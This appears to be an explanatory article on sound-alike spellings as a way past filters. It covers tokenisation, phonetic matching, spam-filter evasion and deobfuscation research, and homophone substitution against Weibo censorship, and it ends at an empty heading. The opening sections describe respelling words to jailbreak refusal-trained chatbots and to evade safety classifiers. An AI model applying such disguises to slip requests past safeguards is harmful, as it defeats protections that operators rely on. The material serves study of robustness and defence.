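# Sound-alike spellings as attacks on language model safeguards

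## Safeguards, tokens and spelling by sound

A sound-alike spelling is a written form that a writer chooses because it sounds like another word, such as "fone" for "phone". Such spellings are common on shop signs and in text messages. They can also get past software, because a person who reads "fone" still thinks of a telephone, whereas a program that searches for "phone" may miss it. Spammers have used them to evade mail filters, Chinese internet users to evade keyword censorship, and social media users to evade automated moderation, real or supposed (their wording is called algospeak). They sometimes also work against the safeguards around language models, the programs behind chatbots.

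In a harmless example, a geography quiz site bans the word "capital" from its chat so that players cannot share answers. One player types "capitall", an old spelling of the word.

The simplest safeguard is a word list. The software splits the message at the spaces and checks each piece for an exact match with a word on the list. If the list contains "capital", the misspelling "capitall" gets through because of its extra letter. A cruder program that looks for "capital" anywhere, even inside a longer word, would stop "capitall", but it would also stop "capitalism" and miss "kapital".

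Suppose the site replaces the list with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or not allowed. Its makers collect thousands of messages, have people label them, and adjust the model until its labels match theirs. The classifier gives each new message a score, and the site blocks any message that scores above a threshold. In training, the classifier has learned a statistical link between "capital" near a country's name and the label "not allowed". Writing "capitall" weakens that link if the training messages contained few odd spellings, but the rest of the sentence ("of France is") still raises the score. The player therefore can't easily tell in advance whether the disguise will work.

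The site might use a chatbot with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer shows the model many unwanted requests, each paired with a refusal, and adjusts it until it produces refusals of its own. The safeguard is then part of the same network that produces the answers. If a user asks for the "capitall" of France, the chatbot may misinterpret the question and give a useless reply. It may also interpret the question correctly and either refuse or answer "Paris", because the odd spelling did not trigger a refusal. A prompt that gets the chatbot to answer in this way is called a jailbreak.

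### What a model receives instead of letters

The classifier and the chatbot usually work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words handled as single units, rather than on letters. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into these tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain the usual method, byte-pair encoding, on a toy text of six words: set, new, new, renew, reset, renew. The procedure starts from single letters and repeatedly joins the pair of units that appears side by side most often. It first joins "n" and "e", which appear together four times, into "ne", and then joins "ne" and "w" into "new". After a few more rounds, "renew" and "set" are units too. Building a real tokeniser takes tens of thousands of such merges on a very large body of text. Hewitt's *Lec 2*, the tokenisation notes for a Columbia University course, gives a vocabulary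 of 50,257 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2 and roughly 200,000 for the later GPT-4o.

In this procedure, a common word becomes a single token even if it is long, while a string that rarely occurred is split into several. In Hewitt's illustration, "undoubtedly" stays whole, but "beeaaaach" becomes "bee", "aaa" and "ach".

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) compared fourteen tokenisers and found that most split "capitall" into "capit" and "all", while two kept "capital" intact, followed by a separate "l". An ordinary typing slip has a similar effect. GPT-4o's tokeniser has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro".

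The software then replaces each token with a number, and each number with a list of values that the model learned in training. The number for "capit" is unrelated to the number for "capital", so if the model treats the two alike, it has learned to do so from examples. The model has to do some of this learning even for correctly spelled words. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) point out in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that GPT-4's tokeniser uses 22 different tokens for "strawberry" across variants with capitals, spaces and punctuation marks, and the model has to learn that all the combinations are one word. They also trained two models of about 800 million parameters that differed only in that one received information about the letters in each token. On questions about how often a letter occurs in a word, that model was right 27.4% of the time and the ordinary model 12.6%. These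 are small models, but the gap suggests that tokens alone preserve little information about spelling.

A sound-alike spelling that is itself a real word causes errors for a different reason. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters, identical except for the tokeniser, and asked them how many days are in a week. When the question used "weak" for "week", six of the fourteen answered incorrectly. Both words have their own tokens, so the tokenisers did not split "weak" into pieces. The models made errors because "weak" already has a meaning of its own.

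### Homophones, respellings and pinyin

A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that can distinguish two words. For example, "pin" and "bin" differ by one phoneme. Many English phonemes can be written in several ways, which makes spelling by sound possible. The same sound is written "f" in "fish", "ph" in "phone" and "gh" in "laugh".

A homophone is an existing word that is pronounced the same as another, like "capitol" and "capital". A near-homophone sounds similar, like "accept" and "except". A phonetic respelling, such as "kapital", is a non-standard spelling that still leads to the right sound. Respellings are easier to filter, because a spell-checker will flag "kapital" and banning it would block little legitimate text. "Capitol" is correct English, so banning it would also block legitimate discussion of Washington.

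Context helps identify the word behind a sound-alike spelling. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "republikan" in a sentence about an American president, where the sound and the sentence together leave little doubt about the intended word. The paper treats homophones such as "to" and "two" separately because they differ in meaning, but a writer can still use one to evade a filter and rely on the sentence to convey the intended meaning. Spelling by sound is also ordinary in code-mixing, where people write two languages in one sentence and one script. For example, Hindi words typed in Latin letters among English words have no single agreed spelling.

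Chinese offers far more room for sound-alike spellings than English does. Each character generally stands for one syllable and one unit of meaning. Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, writes out the syllable and marks its tone, or pitch pattern. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, 姚明进入总决赛 ("Yao Ming reaches the finals"), the seven characters become seven pinyin syllables, *yáo míng jìn rù zǒng jué sài*. Words that differ only in tone, such as *mā* (妈, "mother") and *mǎ* (马, "horse"), are near-homophones. True homophones share the tone as well: 是 ("to be"), 事 ("matter") and 市 ("city") are all *shì*. Mandarin has only about four hundred syllables, tones aside, for many thousands of characters, so a writer who wants to avoid one character can usually choose from several others with the same sound. The replacement is a normal character rather than a misspelling in the English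 sense, and since most people type Chinese by entering pinyin and choosing from a menu, it may look like an honest mistake.

Writing the pinyin itself disguises the text more. When Altıntaş and colleagues put whole questions into pinyin, their models lost an average of 60% of their accuracy without tone marks and 49% with them. Pinyin is rare in training text, and models of this size had evidently seen too little of it to read it well.

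### Disguises that do not work by sound

Some disguised words don't rely on sound. "Cap1tal" relies on visual resemblance, as does replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а". A cipher follows a rule, such as moving each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, which turns "capital" into the unpronounceable "pncvgny". A code word depends on an agreement, for instance that "teapot" means "capital" among these players. An emoji of a parliament building leaves the reader to guess the word. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) also separates phonetic substitution from these other methods, but allows one expression to combine several. Writers do this with "k3wl", which respells "cool" by sound and then replaces a letter with a digit of similar shape.

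A defence needs a different correction for each kind of altered spelling. A table of similar-looking characters will turn "cap1tal" back into "capital", but it will not correct "kapital", which imitates the sound of the word.

### Comparing words by sound and by spelling

To find sound-alikes automatically, a program needs some measure of whether two words sound the same. The oldest one in wide use is Soundex, which archivists adopted so that a family researcher could find a surname in the US census however the census taker had spelled it. The rules in the National Archives' *Soundex System* fit on a card:

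- Keep the first letter. After it, ignore A, E, I, O, U, H, W and Y.
- Turn the other consonants into digits: B, F, P, V give 1; C, G, J, K, Q, S, X, Z give 2; D, T give 3; L gives 4; M, N give 5; R gives 6.
- Count double letters, and neighbouring letters with the same digit, once.
- Stop after three digits, or fill up with zeros.

The code for "Smith" is S530. The S stays, M becomes 5, T becomes 3, the I and H drop out, and a zero fills the fourth place. "Smyth" has the same code because the Y that replaces the I also drops out.

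Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, regardless of how the strings sound. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, turning "intention" into "execution" takes five edits: delete the "i", change "n" to "e" and "t" to "x", insert a "c", and change "n" to "u".

| Pair | Soundex codes | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|
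| Smith / Smyth | S530 / S530 | 1 |
| capital / capitall | C134 / C134 | 1 |
| capital / capitol | C134 / C134 | 1 |
| capital / kapital | C134 / K134 | 1 |
| phone / fone | P500 / F500 | 2 |
| week / weak | W200 / W200 | 1 |
| week / wish | W200 / W200 | 3 |

Both measures make mistakes. Soundex doesn't match "kapital" with "capital" or "fone" with "phone", because it never converts the first letter, and it gives "week" and "wish" the same code. Levenshtein distance separates "week" from "wish", but it rates "weed" and "weak" as equally close to "week". Le and colleagues therefore required both a matching code and a small distance when they searched for human-made respellings. Their version of Soundex also treats a zero as the letter "o" and can keep more of the opening letters unchanged. This removes many false matches, but it still would not match "kapital" with "capital".

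### Who has to recover the word

An attack of this kind works only if the intended reader recovers the word and the safeguard does not. The spelling must therefore be disguised enough to get past the safeguard, but not so much that the reader can't recognize the word. The intended reader varies by setting.

On social media, people can sound out a misspelled word. The filter is separate and usually much simpler, so it can miss words that people understand. In a jailbreak, the language model itself has to interpret the spelling. It must connect "capitall" to "capital" well enough to answer, but without the refusal that "capital" would have triggered. A text model is not trained on audio, so anything it has learned about how these words sound comes from the way people write.

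Language models can often understand a word despite a small typo. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models dictionary definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They kept the definitions that a model had solved, then inserted a random letter or digit into one important word, so that "young" became "youneg", which is split into the tokens "you" and "neg". Google's Gemma 2 still found the answer in 86% of cases with 2 billion parameters, 93% with 9 billion and 95% with 27 billion. The models do not seem to use a separate spell-checking part, since switching off the neurons that responded most to typos also made the smallest model worse on clean text.

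Splitting text into smaller pieces does not hinder models much by itself either. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a Chinese model, received Chinese text cut into single characters, and its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only about 3%. This was an easier test than a respelling because all the characters were correct. The old spellings in *TokSuite*, such as "capitall", are closer to the quiz site's problem. On average, these spellings lowered the billion-parameter models' accuracy by only a fifth. Altıntaş and colleagues compared models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and found the larger ones hardly more robust, except against typing noise, so the benefit of size is less clear than the Gemma figures suggest.

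Researchers score these contests with standard measures such as recall, precision and the F1 score. Suppose the quiz site's chat has 1,000 messages, of which 100 give away an answer, and the classifier flags 80 messages, 60 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of bad messages it catches, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are bad, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here and drops sharply if either figure is poor.

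The players then respell the 60 messages that the classifier had caught, and 30 of them get past it. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the safeguard fails, is 50%. Le and colleagues calculate it this way, leaving out texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Recall has dropped to 30% and precision to 60%, although the classifier has not changed.

However, an attack success rate only measures whether a spelling gets past the safeguard, and the spelling must also keep its meaning. Random letters would get past a word list every time, but nobody could understand them. For attacks on classifiers, researchers therefore need people to judge whether the meaning survived, as Le and colleagues did. For jailbreaks, they can check the chatbot's reply. If it answers "Paris" rather than discussing capital letters, it has recovered the word.

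## How spam filters dealt with disguised words

In the early 2000s, email spammers needed spellings that filters would miss but customers could still read. Joshua Goodman, Gordon Cormack and David Heckerman reported in Communications of the ACM that spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007. Filter makers had to respond quickly to each new disguise. Some tried to recover the original word, while others built filters that didn't need it.

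### Word lists, learned filters and the first disguises

The first spam filters used hand-written rules. In *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007), Brian Hayes pointed out that a rule rejecting the subject line "Free softwares!!" would not catch "Cheap softwares!!". Spammers also got past keyword filters by misspelling words and by putting commas, spaces and exclamation marks inside them, eWeek reported in March 2004.

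Filter makers added common misspellings to their rules. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, had a rule that looked for only four: "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra" and "Viaegra". Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, explain that each matching rule adds to a message's score, and the filter treats the message as spam if its score exceeds a threshold, usually 5. According to SC Media's *Battle of wills*, once most filters could recognize the common digits and symbols that stood in for letters, spammers began replacing them with accented letters.

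A Bayesian filter learns its word list from examples. Researchers built such filters in the late 1990s, and the programmer Paul Graham popularised them with an essay in 2002. The filter splits messages into tokens (here whole words) and gives each one a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the score is the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in all mail. Graham's formula combines the scores of two words, a and b, into ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)). In his filter, "refinance" scored 0.9612 and "lenders" 0.9862, which gives a combined score of 0.9994.

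A statistical spam filter has no score for "V1agra" when the word first arrives, and Graham's program gave unknown words a nearly neutral 0.4. The trick soon stops working because legitimate correspondents hardly ever write "V1agra". Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that by August 2003 the misspelling had a spam score of 0.9998, while the correct spelling had only 0.9848. The gap was unusually wide because Graham corresponded about spam and so received legitimate messages containing "Viagra", but the principle holds for any mailbox. To keep evading the filter this way, a spammer would need nearly every misspelling in a message to be one that nobody had used before.

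Spam filters also did well in other tests from those years. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam ran eleven variants of six open-source filters on 49,086 messages that one person had received between August 2003 and March 2004. Content-based filters could remove 98% of the spam while losing only 0.1% of the legitimate mail.

Both results come from personal mailboxes, where a spammer can't see what the filter has learned. Spammers could test large providers' filters more easily. They opened Hotmail accounts and sent themselves messages until one got through, and they adapted to some techniques within a week of deployment, even though those techniques had worked well on Hotmail's historical data. Microsoft had trained its first filter on the mail of 20 users and then left it unchanged for months. By 2007, according to Communications of the ACM, more than 100,000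 Hotmail volunteers were labelling messages every day.

### Sound or look

Few of these disguises respelled a word by its sound. "V1@gra" and "cap1tal" keep only the look of the word. "V-i-a-g-r-a" and "mort gage" keep the sound and the letters, and change only how a program splits text into words. "Vigra" and "caniso" (for "casino") lose some of both, so the reader has to guess from the remaining letters and the rest of the sentence. *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (Lee and Ng, 2005) gives an example of a phonetic respelling, "Sialis" for the drug Cialis.

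*Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching in Explicit Feature Space* (Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, 2006) lists the 25 most common spellings of "Viagra" in a large collection of spam from 2005. Four are the correct spelling with different capitalization. Twelve double at least one letter, as in "Viaggra", which hardly changes the pronunciation. None replaces a letter with another that sounds the same.

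Some inventors built filters that worked by sound. *Phonetic filtering of undesired email messages* (Daniell and Malik, 2010), a patent filed in 2003, covers checking the phonetic equivalents of the words in an email. *Filtering Obfuscated Email Spam by means of Phonetic String Matching* (Freschi, Seraghiti and Bogliolo, 2006) proposed searching for approximate matches in both the message and a phonetic transcription of it. For the spam of the time, though, handling stray punctuation and look-alike characters was more useful.

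### Counting the spellings

The obvious reply to misspellings is to list them all. Rob Cockerham, who ran a humorous website, showed by April 2004 how long such a list might be. Cockerham first counted the characters that could stand for each letter of "Viagra": 3 for V, 12 for I, 17 for A, 2 for G and 3 for R. As the word contains two As, substitution alone gives

3 × 12 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 17 = 62,424 spellings.

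A spammer can also insert a character before the word, after it or between any two letters, which makes seven places. With 192 printable characters to choose from, the insertions multiply the number of possible spellings by 192⁷, or about 9.6 × 10¹⁵, bringing the total to about 6 × 10²⁰ (600,426,974,379,824,381,952).

Hayes objected in American Scientist that most of those strings are unreadable, because seven random characters obscure a six-letter word. Hayes allowed only punctuation and spaces as insertions, added doubled letters, and still conservatively estimated at least a million readable spellings. That is too many to list, and spammers had hundreds of words to hide. At a million spellings each, 700 words would need 700 million entries. Rules that cover many spellings at once also miss disguises. Lee and Ng tried a program that generates such rules for SpamAssassin, and the rules missed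 6 of their 12 sample disguises.

Spammers used only a tiny fraction of the possible spellings. Hayes read about 10,000 spam messages, found 113 spellings of "Viagra", and searched for them in 88,324 messages collected over three years. The undisguised spellings were by far the most common, but "V1agra" appeared more than 400 times. A handful of spellings, such as "VtAGGReA", appeared once each, all within a few days in June 2006, possibly because someone was testing a random generator. A filter that learned from recent mail could therefore catch many of the disguises on their second appearance, even though nobody could have listed them in advance.

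### Recovering the word with a hidden Markov model

Lee and Ng tried to undo the disguise so that an ordinary filter could read the text. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method already common in speech recognition. Such a model describes a process that moves through hidden states and produces visible symbols, called emissions, as it moves. Here the hidden states are positions in the word the spammer intended, and the emissions are the characters in the email.

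Lee and Ng built the states by arranging a dictionary of 45,475 words as a tree in which words with the same beginning share a path. "Actor" and "action" separate only after "act". The tree has 110,919 states. From each state, the process can move to the next letter, stay and emit an extra character (as in "mort***gage"), or move on without emitting anything, which accounts for a missing letter.

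Common words get a higher probability. Leaving missing letters aside, suppose the process moves on with probability η and stays put with probability 1 − η. The probability of going from "mor" to "mort" is then η times the total frequency of words that begin with "mort", divided by the total frequency of words that begin with "mor". Lee and Ng took these frequencies from a large collection of email.

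The emission probabilities describe how often a given letter appears as a given character. Lee and Ng had only 160 lines of hand-corrected spam, far too few to observe every substitution. They therefore scored each pair of characters on several features: whether the two are identical, how similar they look in Arial, and whether they belong to the same sound group in a scheme based on Soundex. They used the training data to set the weight of each feature. The model can therefore assign a probability to "<" in place of "c" even if no training example contained that substitution.

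Finally, the program looks for the path through the tree that best explains the characters in the email. It scores each path by multiplying the path's probability by the probability that the path would produce those characters. For example, if the dictionary contains only "cat" and "cut", an email with "c4t" could mean either word. In this example, the letter after "c" is "a" with probability 0.6 and "u" with probability 0.4, and "a" appears as "4" with probability 0.05 and "u" with probability 0.001. The other letters contribute equally to both paths. "Cat" gets 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and "cut" gets 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, so the program chooses "cat".

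A real message has too many paths to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm avoids trying them all by keeping only the most probable path to each state and extending those paths one character at a time.

In a first test, the program recovered 59 of 60 variants of "Viagra". It failed on "viaverga", which it converted to "via verge". The main test used 606 lines of real spam containing 849 disguised words, and the program recovered 796 of those words, or 93.8%. The types in the table overlap because one word can combine several.

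| Disguise | Example | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted characters | u-n-s-u-s-c-r-i-b-e | 408 of 425 (96.0%) |
| Changed word boundaries | Re xe finance | 65 of 68 (95.6%) |
| Misspelling | veerrryyy cheeaapp | 268 of 293 (91.5%) |
| Substituted characters | gre4t pr1ces | 160 of 176 (90.9%) |

Lee and Ng also repeated the test with some features removed. A model that checked only whether two characters were identical recovered 86.7% of the disguised words, and better handling of meaningless inserted characters raised this to 93.1%. Adding the sound feature to a model that already compared shapes raised recovery from 93.4% to 93.6%, a difference of about two words. The small gain is consistent with how rare spellings like "Sialis" were in this spam, and it doesn't measure how well the feature would work against a writer who respelled everything by sound.

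The dictionary also caused errors. The program could only choose words in the dictionary, so it turned "corvette" into "corbett" and "dieting" into "editing". Lee and Ng added 26 states, one per letter, that could spell out unknown words. The program then got 80 of 162 such words right, but its success rate on disguised words fell to 92.0%.

The model would also almost certainly fail to correct "weak" to "week", because it returns to its starting state after every word and retains no information about the previous word. Modern spelling correctors can use the rest of the sentence.

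### Accuracy and speed

The first version of Lee and Ng's program processed about 10 characters a second. They raised that to 240 by dropping unpromising paths early, but a message of 2,400 characters would still take ten seconds. A large provider such as Hotmail might receive a billion spam messages a day, and at ten seconds each it would need about 116,000 copies of the program running around the clock.

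The security company Proofpoint made this objection in 2006. In *Exploiting Spammer's Tactics of Obfuscations for Better Corporate Level Spam Filtering*, Sharma and Lewis reported 97% accuracy at 240 letters a second for the hidden Markov model, and 75% accuracy for a faster filter based on edit distance. Proofpoint's 97% is higher than the 93.8% that Lee and Ng had reported, and the company was presenting a competing product, so the comparison is best read as a rough guide.

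Edit distance can fail to distinguish a scrambled word from an innocent one. The Levenshtein distance from "mortgage" is 3 for both the scrambled "mrogtgae" and the innocent word "mortal". Sharma and Lewis used a measure that ignores the order of the letters. It divides the number of letters two words share by the sum of their lengths minus that number. "Mrogtgae" scores 8 ÷ (8 + 8 − 8) = 1 against "mortgage", and "mortal" scores 5 ÷ (8 + 6 − 5), or about 0.56. The measure suits scrambled words better than sound-alike spellings, since "fone" scores only 0.5 against "phone", less than "mortal" scores against "mortgage".

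Their detector combined this score with the word's length, the digits and punctuation marks in it, and whether it was in a dictionary. It decided only whether a word was a disguised form of one of 727 words that spammers often hid, without recovering the original. The best version classified 96.8% of words correctly. Proofpoint then added the detector to its spam filter and tested the combination on 400,000 spam and 112,000 legitimate messages. The detector halved missed spam with almost no extra false alarms, although overall accuracy rose by only about 0.3%.

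Lee and Ng had been much less successful at detecting disguises without decoding them. Their simple classifier judged only 70% of lines correctly, because ordinary email is full of typing errors, odd web addresses and emoticons. Their result is compatible with Proofpoint's because their classifier, unlike Proofpoint's detector, had no list of target words to compare with.

A year later, Lee, Jeong and Choi (a different Lee) shrank the hidden Markov model in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* (2007). In Lee and Ng's tree, the "a" in "viagra" and the "a" in "mortgage" are separate states, although both are equally likely to appear as "@". The 2007 model merges states that share the same emission probabilities into "super-states". A merged "a" no longer has one fixed set of likely next letters, so the program works out those probabilities while it decodes a message.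 They reported far fewer states and similarly high accuracy.

### Filters that compare characters

Other researchers stopped splitting messages into words. Bratko (2006), in *Fighting spam with data compression models*, used a type of file compression that predicts each character from the ones before it and gives probable characters shorter codes, so text that resembles the training data compresses well. Bratko trained one model on spam and another on legitimate mail, and assigned each new message to the class whose model gave it the higher probability.

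The model calculates the probability of a message by multiplying the probabilities of its characters, each given up to six preceding ones. Suppose the training spam contains "agr" ten times, followed by "a" eight times and by "e" twice. The model subtracts half an occurrence from each count, which gives "a" a probability of 7.5 ÷ 10 and "e" 1.5 ÷ 10. It reserves the remaining 0.1 for characters that have never followed "agr", and estimates their probabilities from shorter contexts such as "gr". A disguise like "v1agra" therefore does little to hide the word from the filter, because the ending "agra" still looks like spam, and after a few examples "v1" does too.

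Bratko's filter had the best overall score in the 2005 spam track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a US government-supported programme that compares such systems. The test used 318,482 messages, and each filter received the correct label after every guess. The main measure was the chance that a filter rates a randomly chosen legitimate message as more likely to be spam than a randomly chosen spam message. This chance was 0.051% for Bratko's filter, 0.115% for the runner-up, CRM114, and 0.172% for the word-based SpamBayes. But with filters set to wrongly block 0.1% of legitimate mail, CRM114 missed slightly less spam than Bratko's filter, 3.46% against 3.78%.

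Sculley and colleagues borrowed a method for comparing mutated genes. They split each message into every overlapping piece of a few characters. With three-character pieces, "viagra" becomes "via", "iag", "agr" and "gra", and "v1agra" becomes "v1a", "1ag", "agr" and "gra", so the two words share half their pieces. The program also stores a copy of each piece without its second character, which adds another match because "via" and "v1a" both become "va". A simple classifier then learns a weight for each piece, adjusting the weights whenever it gets a message wrong or only narrowly right.

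At TREC 2006 this filter came second overall. On the public English mail, its error on the same measure was between 0.04% and 0.06%, depending on the version, compared with a median of 0.3% for all entrants. Its error on Chinese mail was even lower, at about 0.002%, but so many filters did well there that participants suspected a flaw in the test set. On one of the two private collections it was slightly worse than the median. Sculley's 2007 follow-up, *Relaxed Online SVMs*, used pieces of exactly four characters, which consistently gave the best results.

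Virus Bulletin (2007) reported that the winner in 2006 was a Bayesian filter that looked at pairs of words, so a filter could score well without working with characters. The TREC tests also scored all mail together, and a filter's rank depends on much besides disguised words. Message headers, for example, helped Bratko's model classify mail.

Character pieces help most when the disguise leaves much of the spelling intact. "Sialis" still shares "ialis" with "Cialis", but "kwik" and "quick" have no run of three characters in common. A filter that uses character pieces has to learn a respelling like "kwik" from new examples, as a word-based filter does.

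### Which tricks died out

At Hotmail, a trick for disguising words lasted longer if it could take many forms. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent there wrote ordinary letters as numerical codes, which a mail program displays as normal text. Legitimate mail almost never does this, so filters could detect it easily, and by 2004 the share had fallen to 0%. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with invisible formatting commands rose from 7% to 15%. Spammers could do this in many ways, some of them hard to detect.

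Graham-Cumming's *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (2004) examined 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% contained some trick, and 20% used simple ones such as accents or punctuation inside words, but the share without any trick was growing. By October 2006, *The Game Goes On*, by two other Sophos researchers, Thomas and Samosseiko (2006), described disguised drug names as "not as common these days". Most filters could detect them, and customers found them hard to read and untrustworthy. Many spammers had started sending their text as pictures instead.

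Calton Pu and Steve Webb made the broadest study of the period in 2006. They ran SpamAssassin's tests on several years of archived spam, averaging 38,889 messages a month, and tracked how often each test matched. In *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), Irwin and Friedman report the totals for Pu and Webb's 495 tests and repeat the study on 169,274 messages of their own.

| Course of the trick | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
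|---|---|---|
| Fell to zero or nearly zero | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Persisted | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Fluctuated or mixed both patterns | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

The similar extinction figures are weaker confirmation than they look. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote new ones, under which a trick that rarely appeared could also count as extinct. They also used a later version of SpamAssassin that shared only 383 tests with its predecessor. Many of the tests in both studies concern forged dates or sender details rather than spelling.

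Calais Guerra and colleagues added the dates when filters began to detect each trick. They ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Disguises that relied on formatting commands declined after a 2004 release added checks for them. All-capital subject lines fell from 13% of spam to 1%. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after SpamAssassin added a rule against them. Most tricks became rarer after detection, which suggests that spammers reacted to the filters. Some of that decline might have happened anyway, because filter makers tend to write a rule when a trick is at its most popular.

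Some old tricks stayed in use. The 2009 rules were the best match for about 60% of the spam from 2010, and older versions matched the rest better. Deleting outdated rules may therefore let old spam back in.

Spammers also still use look-alike letters. emailexpert's *New Research Explores Visual-Based Spam Filtering for Obfuscated Emails* reports that Ali Hossary and Stefano Tomasin of the University of Padova have built a filter that converts each email into an image and examines it as a person would see it. This can expose faint text and swapped letters, but a sound-alike spelling such as "Sialis" looks the same in an image as in the text.

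## Homophones against keyword censorship on Weibo

Chinese internet users have long used homophones to get past keyword filters, whereas spammers who wrote in English seldom spelled by sound. Much of the evidence comes from Sina Weibo, a site similar to Twitter, where users were writing more than 100 million posts a day by the end of 2012. To comply with government rules, Weibo blocks posts that contain certain words, and human censors read and delete others.

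Weibo users protested against censorship with a well-known pun. Chinese internet users call censorship "harmonising", 和谐 (*héxié*), which is a near-homophone of the word for a river crab, 河蟹 (*héxiè*), so people spread jokes about river crabs.

For *Tweeting Under Pressure*, Chen, Zhang and Wilson followed about 280,000 Weibo users for 44 days in spring 2013. People used substitute words in 11 of the 37 news topics the researchers identified, and used them much more within hours of Weibo starting to censor a topic. Only two of the 14 substitutes listed for the most heavily censored topics keep the sound of the original. One is 京wen, which writes half of the place name Jingwen in Latin letters. Most of the rest are nicknames or descriptions, such as "brother no-watch" for an official with an expensive wristwatch.

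Censors can easily add a homophone to a list of forbidden words when thousands of people use the same one. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) therefore describes a program that can choose a different homophone each time it replaces a word.

### Choosing a homophone at random

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues counted 12,166 different characters but only 419 sounds, ignoring tone, in 11.7 million ordinary Weibo posts. Each sound has an average of 29 characters, or more if characters with several readings are counted under each reading. A two-character word therefore has roughly 29 × 29 = 841 possible spellings, including the correct one.

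Few of these spellings are real words. Suppose a Chinese version of the quiz site bans the answer 北京 (*Běijīng*). A player could write 背景 (*bèijǐng*), which means "background", or 被经 (*bèi jīng*), which has the right syllables but isn't a word. The program doesn't consult a dictionary, so it produces many spellings of the second kind. It works as follows:

1. For each character in the forbidden word, it lists all characters with the same sound, ignoring tone.
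2. It scores each character from 0 to 100 by how common it is among characters with that sound.
3. It adds up the scores for every combination. If 被 scores 98 and 经 scores 95, then 被经 scores 193.
4. It keeps the 20 combinations with the highest scores and picks one of them at random.

If the program always produced the same substitute for a keyword, censors would need only one more entry on their list. But random choice alone is weak protection when each keyword has only 20 options. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues' program generated 8,400 different homophones for 422 keywords. Anyone who knows the method can generate them, and a computer can easily search for that many. By comparison, Hayes estimated at least a million readable spellings for a single drug name.

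Common characters make homophones harder to block, because they also appear next to each other in innocent posts. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a filter that searches for 被经 would also stop 他被经理批评了 ("the manager criticised him"), where 被 marks the passive and 经理 means "manager". Blocking 背景 ("background") would stop every post that uses the word. Common characters are also easier for readers to recognise.

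Longer disguises lack this protection because a particular string of four or five characters is rare in ordinary text, and censors could ban it without disturbing many people. For forbidden words of that length, the program therefore keeps only the first or second part of the disguise and relies on the reader to work out the rest.

### What happened to 608 posts

To test the method, Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues took 4,441 posts from Freeweibo, a website that collects posts Weibo has censored. They didn't have Weibo's list of forbidden words, so they inferred it by finding short phrases that were distinctive of the censored posts and adding 43 popular search terms from Freeweibo. Some of the resulting 422 keywords may never have been on Weibo's list.

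They then selected 608 posts, each with a different combination of keywords, and submitted the original and disguised versions of every post from 12 new accounts. For 48 hours after each submission, they checked every minute whether the post was still visible.

| | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible | 552 | 576 |
| Deleted individually within 48 hours | 31 | 177 |
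| Disappeared with a blocked or frozen account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

The study's best-known result is that disguised posts lasted three times as long as the originals, an average of 3.94 hours against 1.3. These averages cover only the 177 disguised posts and 31 originals in the third row of the table. The disguised posts' lifetimes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.51 hours, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

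The comparison leaves out the posts that vanished when Weibo blocked or froze six of the 12 accounts. They make up 86% of the originals that disappeared, but only 26% of the disguised posts. Nobody knows how long the omitted originals would have lasted if their accounts had stayed open, so the threefold difference may not apply to censored posts in general.

The disguise made almost no difference over 48 hours, with about 41% of the visible posts disappearing in each group. It helped slightly at the start, when 95% of the disguised posts became visible, compared with 91% of the originals. The longer lifetime could still be useful to a writer, since a post that stays up for a few more hours can reach more people.

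The test was also easier than a real attempt to spread censored news. Weibo had censored all of these posts before, yet more than half of the originals now stayed up for two days. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest this was because their new accounts had no followers and many of the posts were about old events. Weibo did remove recent posts more often than old ones, whether original or disguised. It rejected only 7 originals and 10 disguised posts on submission, so a keyword filter that blocks posts outright can't have played a large part.

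### Following a post without recovering its words

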